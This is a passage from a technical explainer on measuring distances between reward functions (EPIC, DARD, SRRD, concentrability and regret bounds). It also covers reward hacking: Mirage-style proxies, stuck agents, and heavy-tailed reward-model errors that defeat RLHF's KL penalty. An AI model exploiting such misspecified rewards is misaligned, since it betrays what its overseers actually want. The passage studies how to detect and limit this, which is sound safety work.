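An evaluator who has measured disagreement under D may want to know what it implies for a policy that someone trains later. Let K be the largest value of d_π(s, a)/D(s, a) over all pairs. Then d_π(s, a) ≤ K · D(s, a) for every pair, and adding this up over the disputed pairs gives

share of π's discounted time on disputed pairs ≤ K × disagreement under D

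πB spends 0.1 of its discounted time going to B and 0.9 staying there. With equal weights, D is 1/6 for each pair, so the two ratios are 0.6 and 5.4, and K = 5.4. The disagreement between R₁ and R₂ is 1/6, so the limit is 5.4 × 1/6 = 0.9. This is exactly πB's share, because the disputed pair is also the one with the largest ratio. πA has the same K and the same limit, but its actual share is 0.

No policy in the two rooms can have a K above 5.4 under equal weights, because the agent always starts in the hall and can spend at most 90% of its discounted time on any one pair. Dividing A into ten states raises πB's K to 21.6 and lowers the disagreement to 1/24, but the limit stays at 0.9. So the measured disagreement is hard to interpret without K.

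Researchers who study learning from fixed datasets call K a *concentrability coefficient*. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) defines it for a single policy and also gives a stricter version, the maximum over all policies. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the single-policy version as the main measure of how hard it is to learn a good policy from a dataset. If the policy visits a pair that D gives no weight, K is infinite. In that case, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), no algorithm can guarantee a better policy than the one that collected the data.

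Coverage can also be too broad. Spreading D evenly over all 18 transitions, including the impossible ones, raises πB's K from 5.4 to 16.2. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend covering all plausible transitions but leaving out those that are very unlikely or impossible.

### When a small error limits regret

The same ratio limits how much return an agent can lose by training on the wrong reward function. Let π₁ be a best policy for R₁ and π₂ a best policy for R₂. The regret of using π₂, measured by R₁, is

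J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) = [J₁(π₁) − J₂(π₁)] + [J₂(π₁) − J₂(π₂)] + [J₂(π₂) − J₁(π₂)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because no policy does better than π₂ under R₂. Each of the other brackets compares the returns of one policy under the two reward functions. That gap is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the average difference weighted by d_π, and so at most K/(1 − γ) times the average difference weighted by D. Hence

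regret ≤ 2K/(1 − γ) × L¹ distance under D

where K has to hold for both π₁ and π₂. Gleave and colleagues prove this by a slightly longer route, with a K that must hold at every time step instead of on average over time. In the two rooms, their K is 6.

For R₄ and R₅, the bound is 2 × 5.4 × 10 × 0.0033 = 0.36. The actual regret is 0.09, but the bound is still useful because it is only 4% of the return range. For R₁ and R₂, the bound is 36, which is uninformative because it is four times the return range. For 0.01 × R₁ and −0.01 × R₁, the bound is again 0.36, but the return range is only 0.09, so the bound is uninformative here too.

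One version of the bound needs no weights. If R₁ and R₂ never differ by more than m on any pair, the regret is at most 2m/(1 − γ), whichever pairs the policies visit. This condition is hard to meet. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) find in *Correlated Proxies* that in many realistic cases the training reward differs from the true one by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

If D gives some weight to every pair, K is finite, so in a given environment the regret goes to zero as the L¹ distance does. But no positive L¹ distance is small enough to guarantee low regret for every D. Suppose D gives weight δ to staying in B, and a learned reward function equals R₁ everywhere else but gives slightly more than 1 for staying in B. Its average error is just above δ, and we can make δ as small as we like. Yet an agent that optimizes it goes to B and loses all the return available under R₁. More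 generally, an average error of e allows an error as large as e/δ on a pair with weight δ.

This can easily happen when the data come from a good policy. Let D be the occupancy measure of the policy that goes to A 99% of the time, scaled to add up to 1. Staying in B gets a weight of 0.009, so the average difference between R₁ and R₂ falls to only 0.018. But πB's K is 100, so the regret bound is still 36, as it was with equal weights, and training on R₂ is no safer.

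Optimisation makes low coverage more dangerous, because the agent seeks out whatever the learned reward function overvalues. Skalse and colleagues warn that this moves the agent away from the data used to test that function.

Gleave and colleagues constructed a reward function called Mirage to show the problem. In PointMaze, it equals the true reward except near one state on the far side of a wall, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. With random rollouts as the coverage distribution, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017, less than half that of a learned reward function that produced near-expert policies. Yet the policy trained on Mirage averaged a return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward. An expert's rollouts were even less likely to reach the altered region, and gave a distance of 0.00005. Mixing expert and random actions raised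 the distance to 0.397, because the expert actions often take the agent around the wall and the random actions then move it away from the goal.

In continuous environments, even a broad D gives zero weight to any single point and can give zero weight to a whole path. A reward function can therefore change arbitrarily along an agent's path without affecting the average error. Gleave and colleagues rule this out by assuming that rewards change smoothly between nearby transitions. They then replace K with a distance between the policy's transitions and those in D.

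Good coverage also doesn't help if the size of the error is compared with the wrong quantity. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies reward functions that mix up what people want with the steps towards it. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) explains that paper's example, which has three states: a common state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1, and a goal worth M. The agent has to cross the stepping stone to reach the goal, and afterwards spends a long time back in the common state. The learned reward function is wrong only on the stepping stone, where it gives M/20.

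Suppose M is 1,000 and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average. A full circuit then takes about 102 steps and earns about 10 per step under either reward function. Staying on the stepping stone earns 50 per step under the learned reward function, so the agent stays there and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average. The learned reward for staying is off by 51, which is about 5% of the reward at the goal but about five times what the best policy can earn per step. Van Roy sees the same mistake in an agent trained on people's choices between clips of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent climbed a ladder that leads towards a key and got stuck at the top.

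### Staying close to a reference policy

If a learned reward function is accurate only on the state-action pairs that a reference policy visits, one remedy is to keep the trained policy close to the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues call the learned or hand-written reward function a *proxy* and assume that it correlates with the true reward over the reference policy's state-action pairs, weighted by how often the policy visits them. The proxy and the true reward can differ by any amount on pairs that the reference policy never visits.

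Let r > 0 be this correlation and d₀ the reference policy's shares of discounted time. Measure both rewards relative to their averages under d₀, in units of their standard deviations σ_true and σ_proxy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error term, which has mean 0, has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward under d₀. A new policy can raise the average of this error term, but by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality only by √χ² at most, where

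χ² = Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ (d_π(s, a) − d₀(s, a))² / d₀(s, a)

It follows that

r × (gain in true reward)/σ_true ≥ (gain in proxy reward)/σ_proxy − √(1 − r²) · √χ²

where both gains are changes in the average reward per discounted step. If the gain in proxy reward exceeds λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy√(1 − r²), the true reward must have improved as well. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the same λ as the strength of the penalty in Laidlaw and colleagues' method. The weaker the correlation, the closer the new policy has to stay.

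In the two rooms, suppose the reference policy goes to A 99% of the time and R₂ is the proxy for R₁. The two rewards have a correlation of about 0.82 over the reference policy's state-action pairs, which most people would consider good. Without a penalty, training on R₂ leads to πB and reduces the true return from 8.91 to 0. With the penalty, λ is about 0.18, and switching to πB raises the proxy reward by 0.89 per discounted step but incurs a penalty of 1.81. For smaller shifts towards B, the penalty is also about twice the gain. Returning to the hall makes χ² infinite, because the reference policy never does it. The agent therefore keeps the reference policy and its true return of 8.91.

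This protects the agent against a bad proxy, but the guarantee is about improvement over the reference policy, not regret relative to the best policy. If χ² has to stay finite, an agent whose reference policy always goes to B could never discover A, even with a perfect reward function. Nobody can calculate r without knowing the true reward, so in practice people have to tune the strength of the penalty.

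Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and a language model. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, which correlates with shorter commutes as long as people drive normally. In all four settings, penalising changes in the occupancy measure produced policies that did better under the true reward. Penalising changes in the action probabilities was hard to tune in some settings. A small change in the agent's actions can lead it to very different states, and this difference shows up in the occupancy measure but not in the action probabilities.

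RLHF normally penalises changes in action probabilities using the *KL divergence*, which is the average, over the new policy's actions, of the logarithm of each action's new probability divided by its old one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail if errors in the learned reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size. A policy can then get an arbitrarily high learned reward with almost no KL penalty, while its true reward is no better than before.

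For example, suppose the reference policy gets a learned reward above 1,000 once in a billion answers. Raising this to once in a thousand increases the average reward by about 1, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013. The χ² divergence for the same change is about 1,000, because it divides by the old probability instead of taking a logarithm.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise the true reward without limit if the errors and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper bound. The two public reward models they tested seemed to have light tails. They searched for text with an extremely high score, and calculated that using the best result 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only 0.026. But they think real reward models probably violate the independence assumption, and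 they conclude that the KL penalty can't be the only reason RLHF works as well as it does.

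## Discounting differences that do not affect behaviour: EPIC and DARD

Counting disputed pairs, averaging the differences and squaring the differences all put R₃ further from R₁ than R₂ is, because they count the shaping in R₃ as a difference. A better comparison would first remove from each reward function everything that can't affect behaviour, and then measure how much the remainders differ. This requires knowing which changes to a reward function don't affect behaviour.

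### Scaling and potential shaping

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number λ multiplies every return by λ, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Potential shaping changes individual rewards by different amounts, and its effect on a whole rollout is easiest to see by adding up the first three steps:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂))

The term for each intermediate state appears twice with opposite signs. The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the second contains −γΦ(s₁), and the Φ(s₂) terms cancel in the same way, leaving γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Over T steps, the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which can distort Episode Return Correlation. In an endless rollout, only −Φ(s₀) remains, whatever the agent does.

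In the two rooms, the shaping in R₃ adds 3.5 for going to A, −0.5 for each step of staying there and −4.1 for returning to the hall. For B, it adds 0.8 for going and −0.2 for staying. The totals for three policies are:

- πA: 3.5 − 9 × 0.5 = −1
- πB: 0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1
- moving back and forth between H and A: (3.5 − 0.9 × 4.1) / (1 − 0.81) = −1

All three equal −Φ(H). The derivation doesn't use the transition dynamics, because the terms cancel along any path. If someone locked the door to A or made it unreliable, R₁ and R₃ would still favour the same policies.

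Gleave and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if one can be turned into the other by scaling and shaping:

R′(s, a, s′) = λR(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with λ > 0

Potential shaping can add a constant to every reward. For example, setting Φ to −10 in every state adds 1 when γ = 0.9, since 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that for any added term that isn't potential shaping, there is some reward function and some dynamics for which none of the original best policies is still a best policy. If the dynamics are known and fixed, S′-redistribution is also harmless. It moves reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the average. EPIC is meant to work without knowing the dynamics, so it doesn't remove differences due to S′-redistribution.

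### EPIC step by step

One way to ignore shaping is to search for the potential and scale that bring one reward function as close as possible to the other. Gleave and colleagues used this search as a baseline, called NPEC, with a neural network representing the potential. On PointMass, NPEC gave a distance of 0.58 between two equivalent reward functions, when it should have been 0. *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison*, or EPIC, replaces the search with a formula.

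The first step is *canonicalisation*, which replaces each reward function with a standard version that is the same for all shaped copies:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for random draws. S and S′ are independent draws from a chosen distribution over states, D_S, and A is a draw from a chosen distribution over actions. Write m(s) for the average reward for leaving state s with a random action and landing in a random state, and m for the average of m(s) over all states. The formula becomes

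C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm

Shaping changes each of the four terms. With Φ̄ for the average potential under D_S, the changes are:

| Term | What shaping adds to it |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γm(s′) | γ²Φ̄ − γΦ(s′) |
| −m(s) | Φ(s) − γΦ̄ |
| −γm | γΦ̄ − γ²Φ̄ |

The right-hand column adds up to zero. The second term removes the potential of the next state, the third removes that of the current state, and the last removes the leftover averages and any constant added to all rewards.

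To apply this to the two rooms, we need a reward for all 18 combinations of state, action and next state, including the 12 that can't happen. Suppose that R₁, R₂, R₄ and R₅ depend only on the state and action, so that "staying in A" is worth 1 under R₁ wherever the agent lands, and that R₃ adds its shaping to all 18. Let all the distributions be uniform. For staying in A, the canonical reward under R₁, where m(A) = 1/2 and m = 1/6, is

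1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.9 × 1/6 = 0.8

Under R₃, m(A) = −2.1 and m = −0.1, which gives

0.5 − 0.9 × 2.1 + 2.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.8

The same happens on every other transition:

| Transition | R₁ | R₃ | R₁ and R₃ after canonicalisation | R₂ after canonicalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H to A | 0 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| H to B | 0 | 0.8 | −0.15 | 0.45 |
| Stay in A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| A to H | 0 | −4.1 | −0.65 | −0.95 |
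| Stay in B | 0 | −0.2 | −0.15 | 1.45 |
| B to H | 0 | −1.1 | −0.15 | −1.45 |

The second step removes differences in scale by computing the *Pearson distance* √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two canonical rewards over transitions drawn from a coverage distribution D. Episode Return Correlation applies the same formula to the returns of whole rollouts.

Over the 18 transitions, the canonical versions of R₁ and R₂ have variances of 0.128 and 0.552 and a covariance of 0.083. Their correlation is 0.083/√(0.128 × 0.552) = 0.31, so their EPIC distance is about 0.59.

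| | R₁ and R₂ | R₁ and R₃ | R₄ and R₅ | 0.01 × R₁ and −0.01 × R₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC distance | 0.59 | 0 | 0.006 | 1 |
| Share of return range lost | 100% | 0% | 1% | 100% |

This corrects the errors of the L² distance. Shaping no longer affects the distance, and two tiny reward functions with opposite signs are now as far apart as possible. The version of R₁ with an extra reward of 5 for returning from A passed the test on five policies, but EPIC gives a distance of 0.74 between it and R₁. The choice of rewards for impossible transitions makes little difference here. If staying in a room earned its reward only when the agent landed in that room, the distance between R₁ and R₂ would be 0.57 instead of 0.59.

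The distance does not estimate lost return, though. Training on R₂ instead of R₁ loses all of the return, and so does training on −0.01 × R₁ instead of 0.01 × R₁, but the distances are 0.59 and 1 respectively.

The distance also depends on the coverage distribution. If we give room B a weight of 1% instead of a third, as both a starting point and a destination, and split the rest equally between the hall and A, the distance between R₁ and R₂ falls to 0.16. Leaving B out altogether brings it to 0, because R₁ and R₂ are identical everywhere else.

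EPIC is a *pseudometric*, which means that it is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality and can be zero between two different reward functions. The triangle inequality is useful when the true reward is hard to evaluate. A benchmark's creators can choose a stand-in that is easier to evaluate and measure its distance from the true reward once. If that distance is 0.05 and a learned reward function is 0.10 from the stand-in, the learned reward function is at most 0.15 from the true reward.

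### The regret bound, and how policies return

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret. Let π₁ and π₂ be best policies for R₁ and R₂. Then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ 16K‖R₁‖₂ / (1 − γ) × EPIC distance

where ‖R₁‖₂ is the L² norm of R₁, a measure of how large its rewards are. K is the coverage ratio from the bound for the L¹ distance, in the stricter version that has to hold for both policies at every time step.

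The EPIC distance does not involve a policy, but K depends on which states the two best policies visit. Computing K exactly would require finding both policies, which EPIC is used to avoid.

A uniform D avoids this problem in a finite environment, because K is then never more than the number of combinations of state, action and next state. That is 18 in the two rooms, under any dynamics. The price is a very loose bound. For R₄ and R₅, using the root mean square of R₄ over the 18 transitions as its norm, the bound is

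16 × 18 × 0.57 / 0.1 × 0.006 ≈ 9.9

The actual regret is 0.09, and no policy could lose more than 9. The bound guarantees that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but at the distances people are likely to measure, it probably won't rule out any possible regret.

Skalse and colleagues extend the bound to any two policies where π₂ has at least as high a return as π₁ under R₂, so it also covers training that stops early. They also prove that no bound of this kind holds for EPIC once regret is divided by the return range.

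A large distance doesn't guarantee high regret either. Gleave and colleagues point out that this is true of any distance that has to work for all dynamics. In an environment that moves to a random state whatever action the agent takes, every policy has the same expected return, so regret is always zero.

### The PointMaze experiment

Because the bound is so loose, the practical case for EPIC rests largely on experiments. In one, PointMaze, an agent has to steer around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues trained four reward functions on synthetic data generated from the true one. "Regression" learned from the true rewards of individual transitions, and "Preferences" from comparisons between five-step clips. The other two came from *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), which learns from an expert's demonstrations by training a reward function and a *generator* policy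 against each other. One based its rewards on the state alone, the other on the state and action.

They measured each distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions, taken from the rollouts of a random policy, an expert, and a mixture that switched between the two with 5% probability at each step. Then they trained new policies on every reward function, nine times each, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. They also tested Mirage, whose extra reward lies behind the wall.

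| Reward function | Distance, random rollouts | Distance, expert rollouts | Distance, mixture | True return, original maze | True return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
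| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

(The distance of the true reward from itself isn't exactly 0 because all the distances are estimates from samples.)

The four learned reward functions ranked in the same order under all three distributions, and none of their distances changed by a factor of two or more. NPEC was much less stable. Its distance from the true reward was 96 times as large for state-only AIRL as for Preferences on random rollouts, but only twice as large on expert rollouts.

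The AIRL results are the best evidence for comparing reward functions directly. The generator policies trained alongside the two AIRL rewards did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05, about the same as policies trained on the true reward. An evaluator who looked only at those policies would have approved both reward functions. But new policies trained from scratch on the same rewards returned −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions the generators made, but not on those a new policy makes while still learning. EPIC gave both reward functions a large distance from the true reward under every coverage distribution, including the expert's, even though Gleave and colleagues had favoured AIRL by training five copies and keeping the one with the highest true return.

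The distances also predicted which rewards would fail after the wall moved, although all the coverage data came from the original maze. They were less useful for telling good reward functions apart. Regression was closer to the true reward than Preferences, but policies trained on Preferences did better in the altered maze. They even did better than policies trained on the true reward, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two returns don't overlap. A learned reward function can be easier to train on than the true one, and its distance from the true one doesn't measure this.

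Poor coverage can make a good reward function look bad, as well as hide the error in Mirage. When Gleave and colleagues confined the random policy to a small square that didn't include the goal, Regression's distance rose to 0.705, almost the same as the state-only AIRL reward's 0.713. Mirage's distance was again close to 0. The experiment therefore supports EPIC as a way to detect badly wrong reward functions, if the coverage distribution includes the places where they are wrong.

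### Rewards for transitions that can't happen

EPIC's canonicalisation draws the next state independently of the current state and action. In a maze or a kitchen, most of the resulting transitions are impossible. A hand-written reward function has a definite value for them, but a learned one has probably never been trained on anything like them. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A neural network's reward for this is likely to be arbitrary, and EPIC averages it into the canonical rewards of transitions that do happen.

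Gleave and colleagues calculate how far one such error spreads. If a reward is wrong by λ on the transition from x to x′ with action u, the correction that EPIC adds to a transition's reward changes by at most

λ × (1 + γD_S(x)) × D_A(u) × D_S(x′)

With uniform distributions in the two rooms, this is 0.22λ, so an error of 10 on one impossible transition can shift the canonical reward of another transition by 2.2. Such errors can occur on any of the 12 impossible transitions.

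Suppose a learned reward function matches R₃ on the six possible transitions and outputs 0 for the other 12. An agent would behave exactly as it does under R₁, yet the function's EPIC distance from R₁ is 0.54, nearly as large as R₂'s. Restricting the coverage distribution to the six possible transitions lowers the distance only to 0.35, because the canonicalisation still averages over all 18. Skalse and colleagues add that using different distributions for the canonicalisation and the correlation, which Gleave and colleagues allow, breaks some of EPIC's theoretical guarantees.

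Wulfe and colleagues propose the *Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance*, or DARD. It keeps the Pearson distance but draws next states from a model of the environment:

C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here S′ is a state that the agent could reach from s, and S″ is one that it could reach from s′. The average rewards for leaving s and s′ now involve only possible transitions. The last term can still include impossible transitions, because it pairs S′ with a state that follows s′. This pairing is needed because the two averages leave γ²Φ(S″) and −γΦ(S′) uncancelled when the reward is shaped, and a reward for going from S′ to S″ removes both. The cancellation works even if the model of the environment is wrong.

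With the six possible transitions as coverage, DARD gives a distance of 0.56 between R₁ and R₂, 0 between R₁ and R₃, and 0.005 between R₄ and R₅, close to the EPIC distances. For the learned copy of R₃ that outputs 0 on impossible transitions, DARD gives 0.24, compared with EPIC's 0.35, if "go to A" and "stay" count as one action and "go to B" and "return" as the other. The remaining error comes from DARD's last term, which still includes impossible transitions such as choosing "stay" in B and landing in A.

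### DARD's experiments

Wulfe and colleagues compared DARD and EPIC in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent travels to a goal while avoiding moving balls. In Reacher, a robot arm moves its tip to a target. They used five reward functions besides the true one:

- "Shaped" is the true reward with potential shaping.
- "Noisy" equals Shaped on possible transitions and is random noise on impossible ones.
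- "Regression" is a neural network fitted to Shaped on real transitions.
- "Regression, mismatched" is the same kind of network fitted to randomly combined states and actions, like those that EPIC uses.
- "Preferences" is a network fitted to comparisons between clips.

The table shows each reward function's distances from the true reward, computed using random rollouts for coverage, and the average true return of policies trained on it.

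| Reward function | Bouncing Balls: DARD | EPIC | Return | Reacher: DARD | EPIC | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Noisy | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression, mismatched | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

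In Bouncing Balls, Regression has an EPIC distance from the true reward close to 0.71, the value for uncorrelated rewards, but policies trained on it did as well as any. The mismatched version had an EPIC distance of only 0.014, which supports the explanation that impossible transitions cause the error. In Reacher, policies trained on Preferences earned less than half as much as those trained on Regression. DARD correctly puts Regression closer to the true reward, but EPIC puts Preferences closer.

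The experiment's design somewhat favours DARD. In Bouncing Balls, the networks received the squared distance between the two states as an input, and Wulfe and colleagues chose the networks' inputs to make errors on impossible transitions likely. The size of a DARD distance is also hard to interpret. In Reacher, return fell from 82.3 to 32.8 when the distance rose from 0.050 to 0.064, but in Bouncing Balls a reward with a distance of 0.110 produced a higher return than the true reward did.

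In a larger test, Wulfe and colleagues generated 128 random reward functions for Reacher by varying the weights on the distance to the target, the size of the arm's movements and the bonus for arriving. Smaller DARD distances generally went with higher true returns. Some exceptions had low distances but very sparse rewards, and policies trained on them didn't learn the task in the time available. A distance between reward functions isn't supposed to predict such training failures.

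DARD needs a model of the environment, which often has to be learned too. Replacing the exact or near-exact model with a neural network barely changed the distances on random rollouts. On expert rollouts in Reacher, it lowered the distance for Regression from 0.184 to 0.143. The learned model predicted movements that were too large, which put the arm clearly away from the target, and the reward is easier to predict there. Errors like this can hide serious differences, as in Wulfe and colleagues' example of a driving model that never predicts collisions. If the coverage data don't contain any collisions either, DARD may treat two reward functions that differ only on collisions as equivalent.

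### Where DARD fails

DARD did badly on PointMaze, a task that Gleave and colleagues had used. Its distance for a regression model was 0.195 on random rollouts and 0.480 on expert ones, compared with EPIC distances of 0.015 and 0.034. The agent in PointMaze moves only a little at each step, so nearby transitions have almost the same reward. DARD subtracts the average reward of nearby transitions, leaving mostly the network's noise. When Wulfe and colleagues made each step five times as long, DARD's distances fell to 0.016 and 0.048. They recommend DARD only where at least some nearby transitions have clearly different rewards.

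Skalse and colleagues object that DARD comes with no regret bound. They also point out that it removes only potential shaping, although it uses the dynamics and could therefore remove S′-redistribution as well. The lack of a bound is a serious problem, as the two rooms show. There, if rewards depend only on the state and action, DARD's canonical reward for an action is its immediate reward plus γ times the average reward available in the next state, minus the average of this total over both actions. It looks two steps ahead and no further. Now add the following amounts to R₁:

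| Transition | Added reward | Average reward added in the next state | Two-step total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H to A | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| H to B | −1.8 | 4 | −1.8 + 0.9 × 4 = 1.8 |
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to H | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 2.2 | 4 | 2.2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.8 |
| B to H | 5.8 | 0 | 5.8 |

The two actions in each state have the same two-step total, so DARD's canonicalisation removes the addition. With the six possible transitions as coverage, the DARD distance between R₁ and the altered reward function is therefore 0. But under the altered function, πB earns −1.8 + 9 × 2.2 = 18, the highest return possible, while πA earns 10.8. No optimal policy for the altered function ever enters A, so an agent trained on it earns none of the return available under R₁. The EPIC distance, with uniform coverage over the 18 transitions, is 0.73.

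This case shows that a small DARD distance does not guarantee low regret, even with complete coverage of the possible transitions and a perfect model of the environment. I constructed it to make DARD fail, and a learned reward function is unlikely to make exactly these errors.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of randomly generated reward functions in small random environments and measured how well each distance tracked regret. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD, so DARD's use of the environment's dynamics made almost no difference here. But the reward functions were exact, with no untrained regions where a network's outputs would be unreliable, so the experiment couldn't show DARD's main advantage.

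### When most transitions are missing from the data

Both formulas assume that the reward is available for every transition they use, but sometimes there is only a log of transitions with their rewards. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, illustrate how little such a log may contain. A ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 combinations of starting square, action and next square, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of these transitions.

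The usual estimate of EPIC's averages sums the available rewards but divides by the full number of transitions, including any missing from the data. Missing rewards therefore count as 0, and the shaping no longer cancels. Nyanhongo and colleagues demonstrate this with eight states and one action. They give every transition a reward of 1, add random shaping 1,000 times, and compute one canonical reward each time. This canonical reward should always be the same, but its standard deviation rises from 0 when every transition is in the data to 2.84 when about a third are missing and 7.36 when about 77% are missing. DARD's estimate varies less because it uses fewer distant states.

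Their alternative, the *Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance* or SRRD, starts from averages over transitions that are actually in the data:

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄)]

S₁ and S₂ are states that follow s′ and s. S₃ stands for all the starting states in the data, and S₄ for the states that follow them. Because these four groups of states differ, shaping leaves a remainder:

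E[γ²Φ(S₁) − γ²Φ(S₄) + γΦ(S₃) − γΦ(S₂)]

SRRD removes it with four more average rewards, using the states S₅ that follow S₁ and the states S₆ that follow S₂:

E[γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆)]

The first two terms remove the potentials of S₁ and S₄, and the potentials they introduce for S₅ cancel each other. The last two terms do the same for S₂ and S₃, with S₆ in place of S₅. SRRD then takes the Pearson distance, as EPIC and DARD do.

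Two of the eight terms still pair states that don't normally follow each other, S₄ with S₅ and S₃ with S₆. The data are likely to contain some of these pairs, because S₁ is part of S₄ and S₂ is part of S₃. Nyanhongo and colleagues prove a result comparing how much shaping each method leaves behind. They assume that almost no transitions are missing between states and their natural successors, which is a strong assumption for a small log of a large environment.

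They tested SRRD on seven domains, from simple grids to the video games StarCraft II and Montezuma's Revenge and the hospital records in MIMIC-IV, and report that it consistently did better than EPIC and DARD when data were sparse. They also learned reward functions from the behaviour of different agents and used the distances to identify which agent each came from. SRRD gave smaller distances between rewards from the same agent and larger ones between rewards from different agents. These distances are useful for interpreting behaviour, but recognising an agent by its reward function is easier than showing that the function is safe to optimise. SRRD needs more computation than EPIC and about as much as DARD.

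### Independence from the dynamics

Whether to use EPIC or DARD depends mainly on whether the environment will change. Suppose two reward functions agree on all six possible transitions in the two rooms, but one of them also gives a reward of 100 for going directly from A to B. While a wall separates the rooms, this makes no difference to any policy. If someone later puts a door in the wall, an agent trained on that reward function will use the door as often as it can. EPIC with uniform coverage counts this difference even while the wall is there, whereas DARD, with a model of the rooms as they are now, mostly leaves it out.

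Wulfe and colleagues accept that it is reasonable to treat such reward functions as different when the dynamics are unknown, but argue that in many physical settings the dynamics won't change much between training and use. The same mechanics apply to a robot arm in the factory as in the laboratory, so a reward for teleporting will never affect its behaviour. However, the dynamics also include the walls, doors and people around the robot, which often change.

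For a learned reward function, EPIC's broader coverage is useful only to the extent that the values it averages are reliable. The result for mismatched regression suggests training the reward function on the same unusual transitions that EPIC will use. Wulfe and colleagues could do this because they had a formula for the true reward. Human labellers can judge a plausible change, such as a new door, but a question about a robot that jumps across the room probably has no right answer. A sensible compromise is to cover only the changes that could really happen, though someone must decide in advance which those are.

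## Comparing where the optimised policies spend their time

EPIC and DARD both require someone to choose a coverage distribution. Another approach is to find the best policy for each reward function and compare where the two policies spend their time. Nobody has to pick a test policy, because optimising the two reward functions produces both policies. However, the result holds only for one environment and depends on an optimiser that can find the best policies, so this approach has the same problems as judging a reward function by its trained policy.

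### Distance between the best policies

Let π be a best policy for R and π′ a best policy for R′. Let d(s, a) and d′(s, a) be the shares of discounted time that they spend on each state-action pair. Two common distances between them are

L¹ = Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ |d(s, a) − d′(s, a)|

total variation = ½ × L¹

Total variation is 0 if the two policies spend the same share of their time on each state-action pair, and 1 if they have no state-action pair in common. If we pick one of the policies with a fair coin flip and draw a random step from it, the best possible guess from that state-action pair about which policy we picked is right with probability (1 + total variation)/2.

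The χ² divergence of d from d′ isn't symmetric, and it is infinite if π visits a state-action pair that π′ never visits. This often happens with two optimised policies, so total variation is the better choice for comparing them. χ² is more useful when d′ belongs to a policy that visits a wide range of pairs.

In the two rooms, πA spends 0.1 of its discounted time going to A and 0.9 staying there, and πB does the same with B. The L¹ distance between their occupancy measures is 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 2, the total variation is 1 and χ² is infinite.

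A small distance guarantees similar returns. The expected return is the sum of d(s, a)R(s, a) divided by 1 − γ, so

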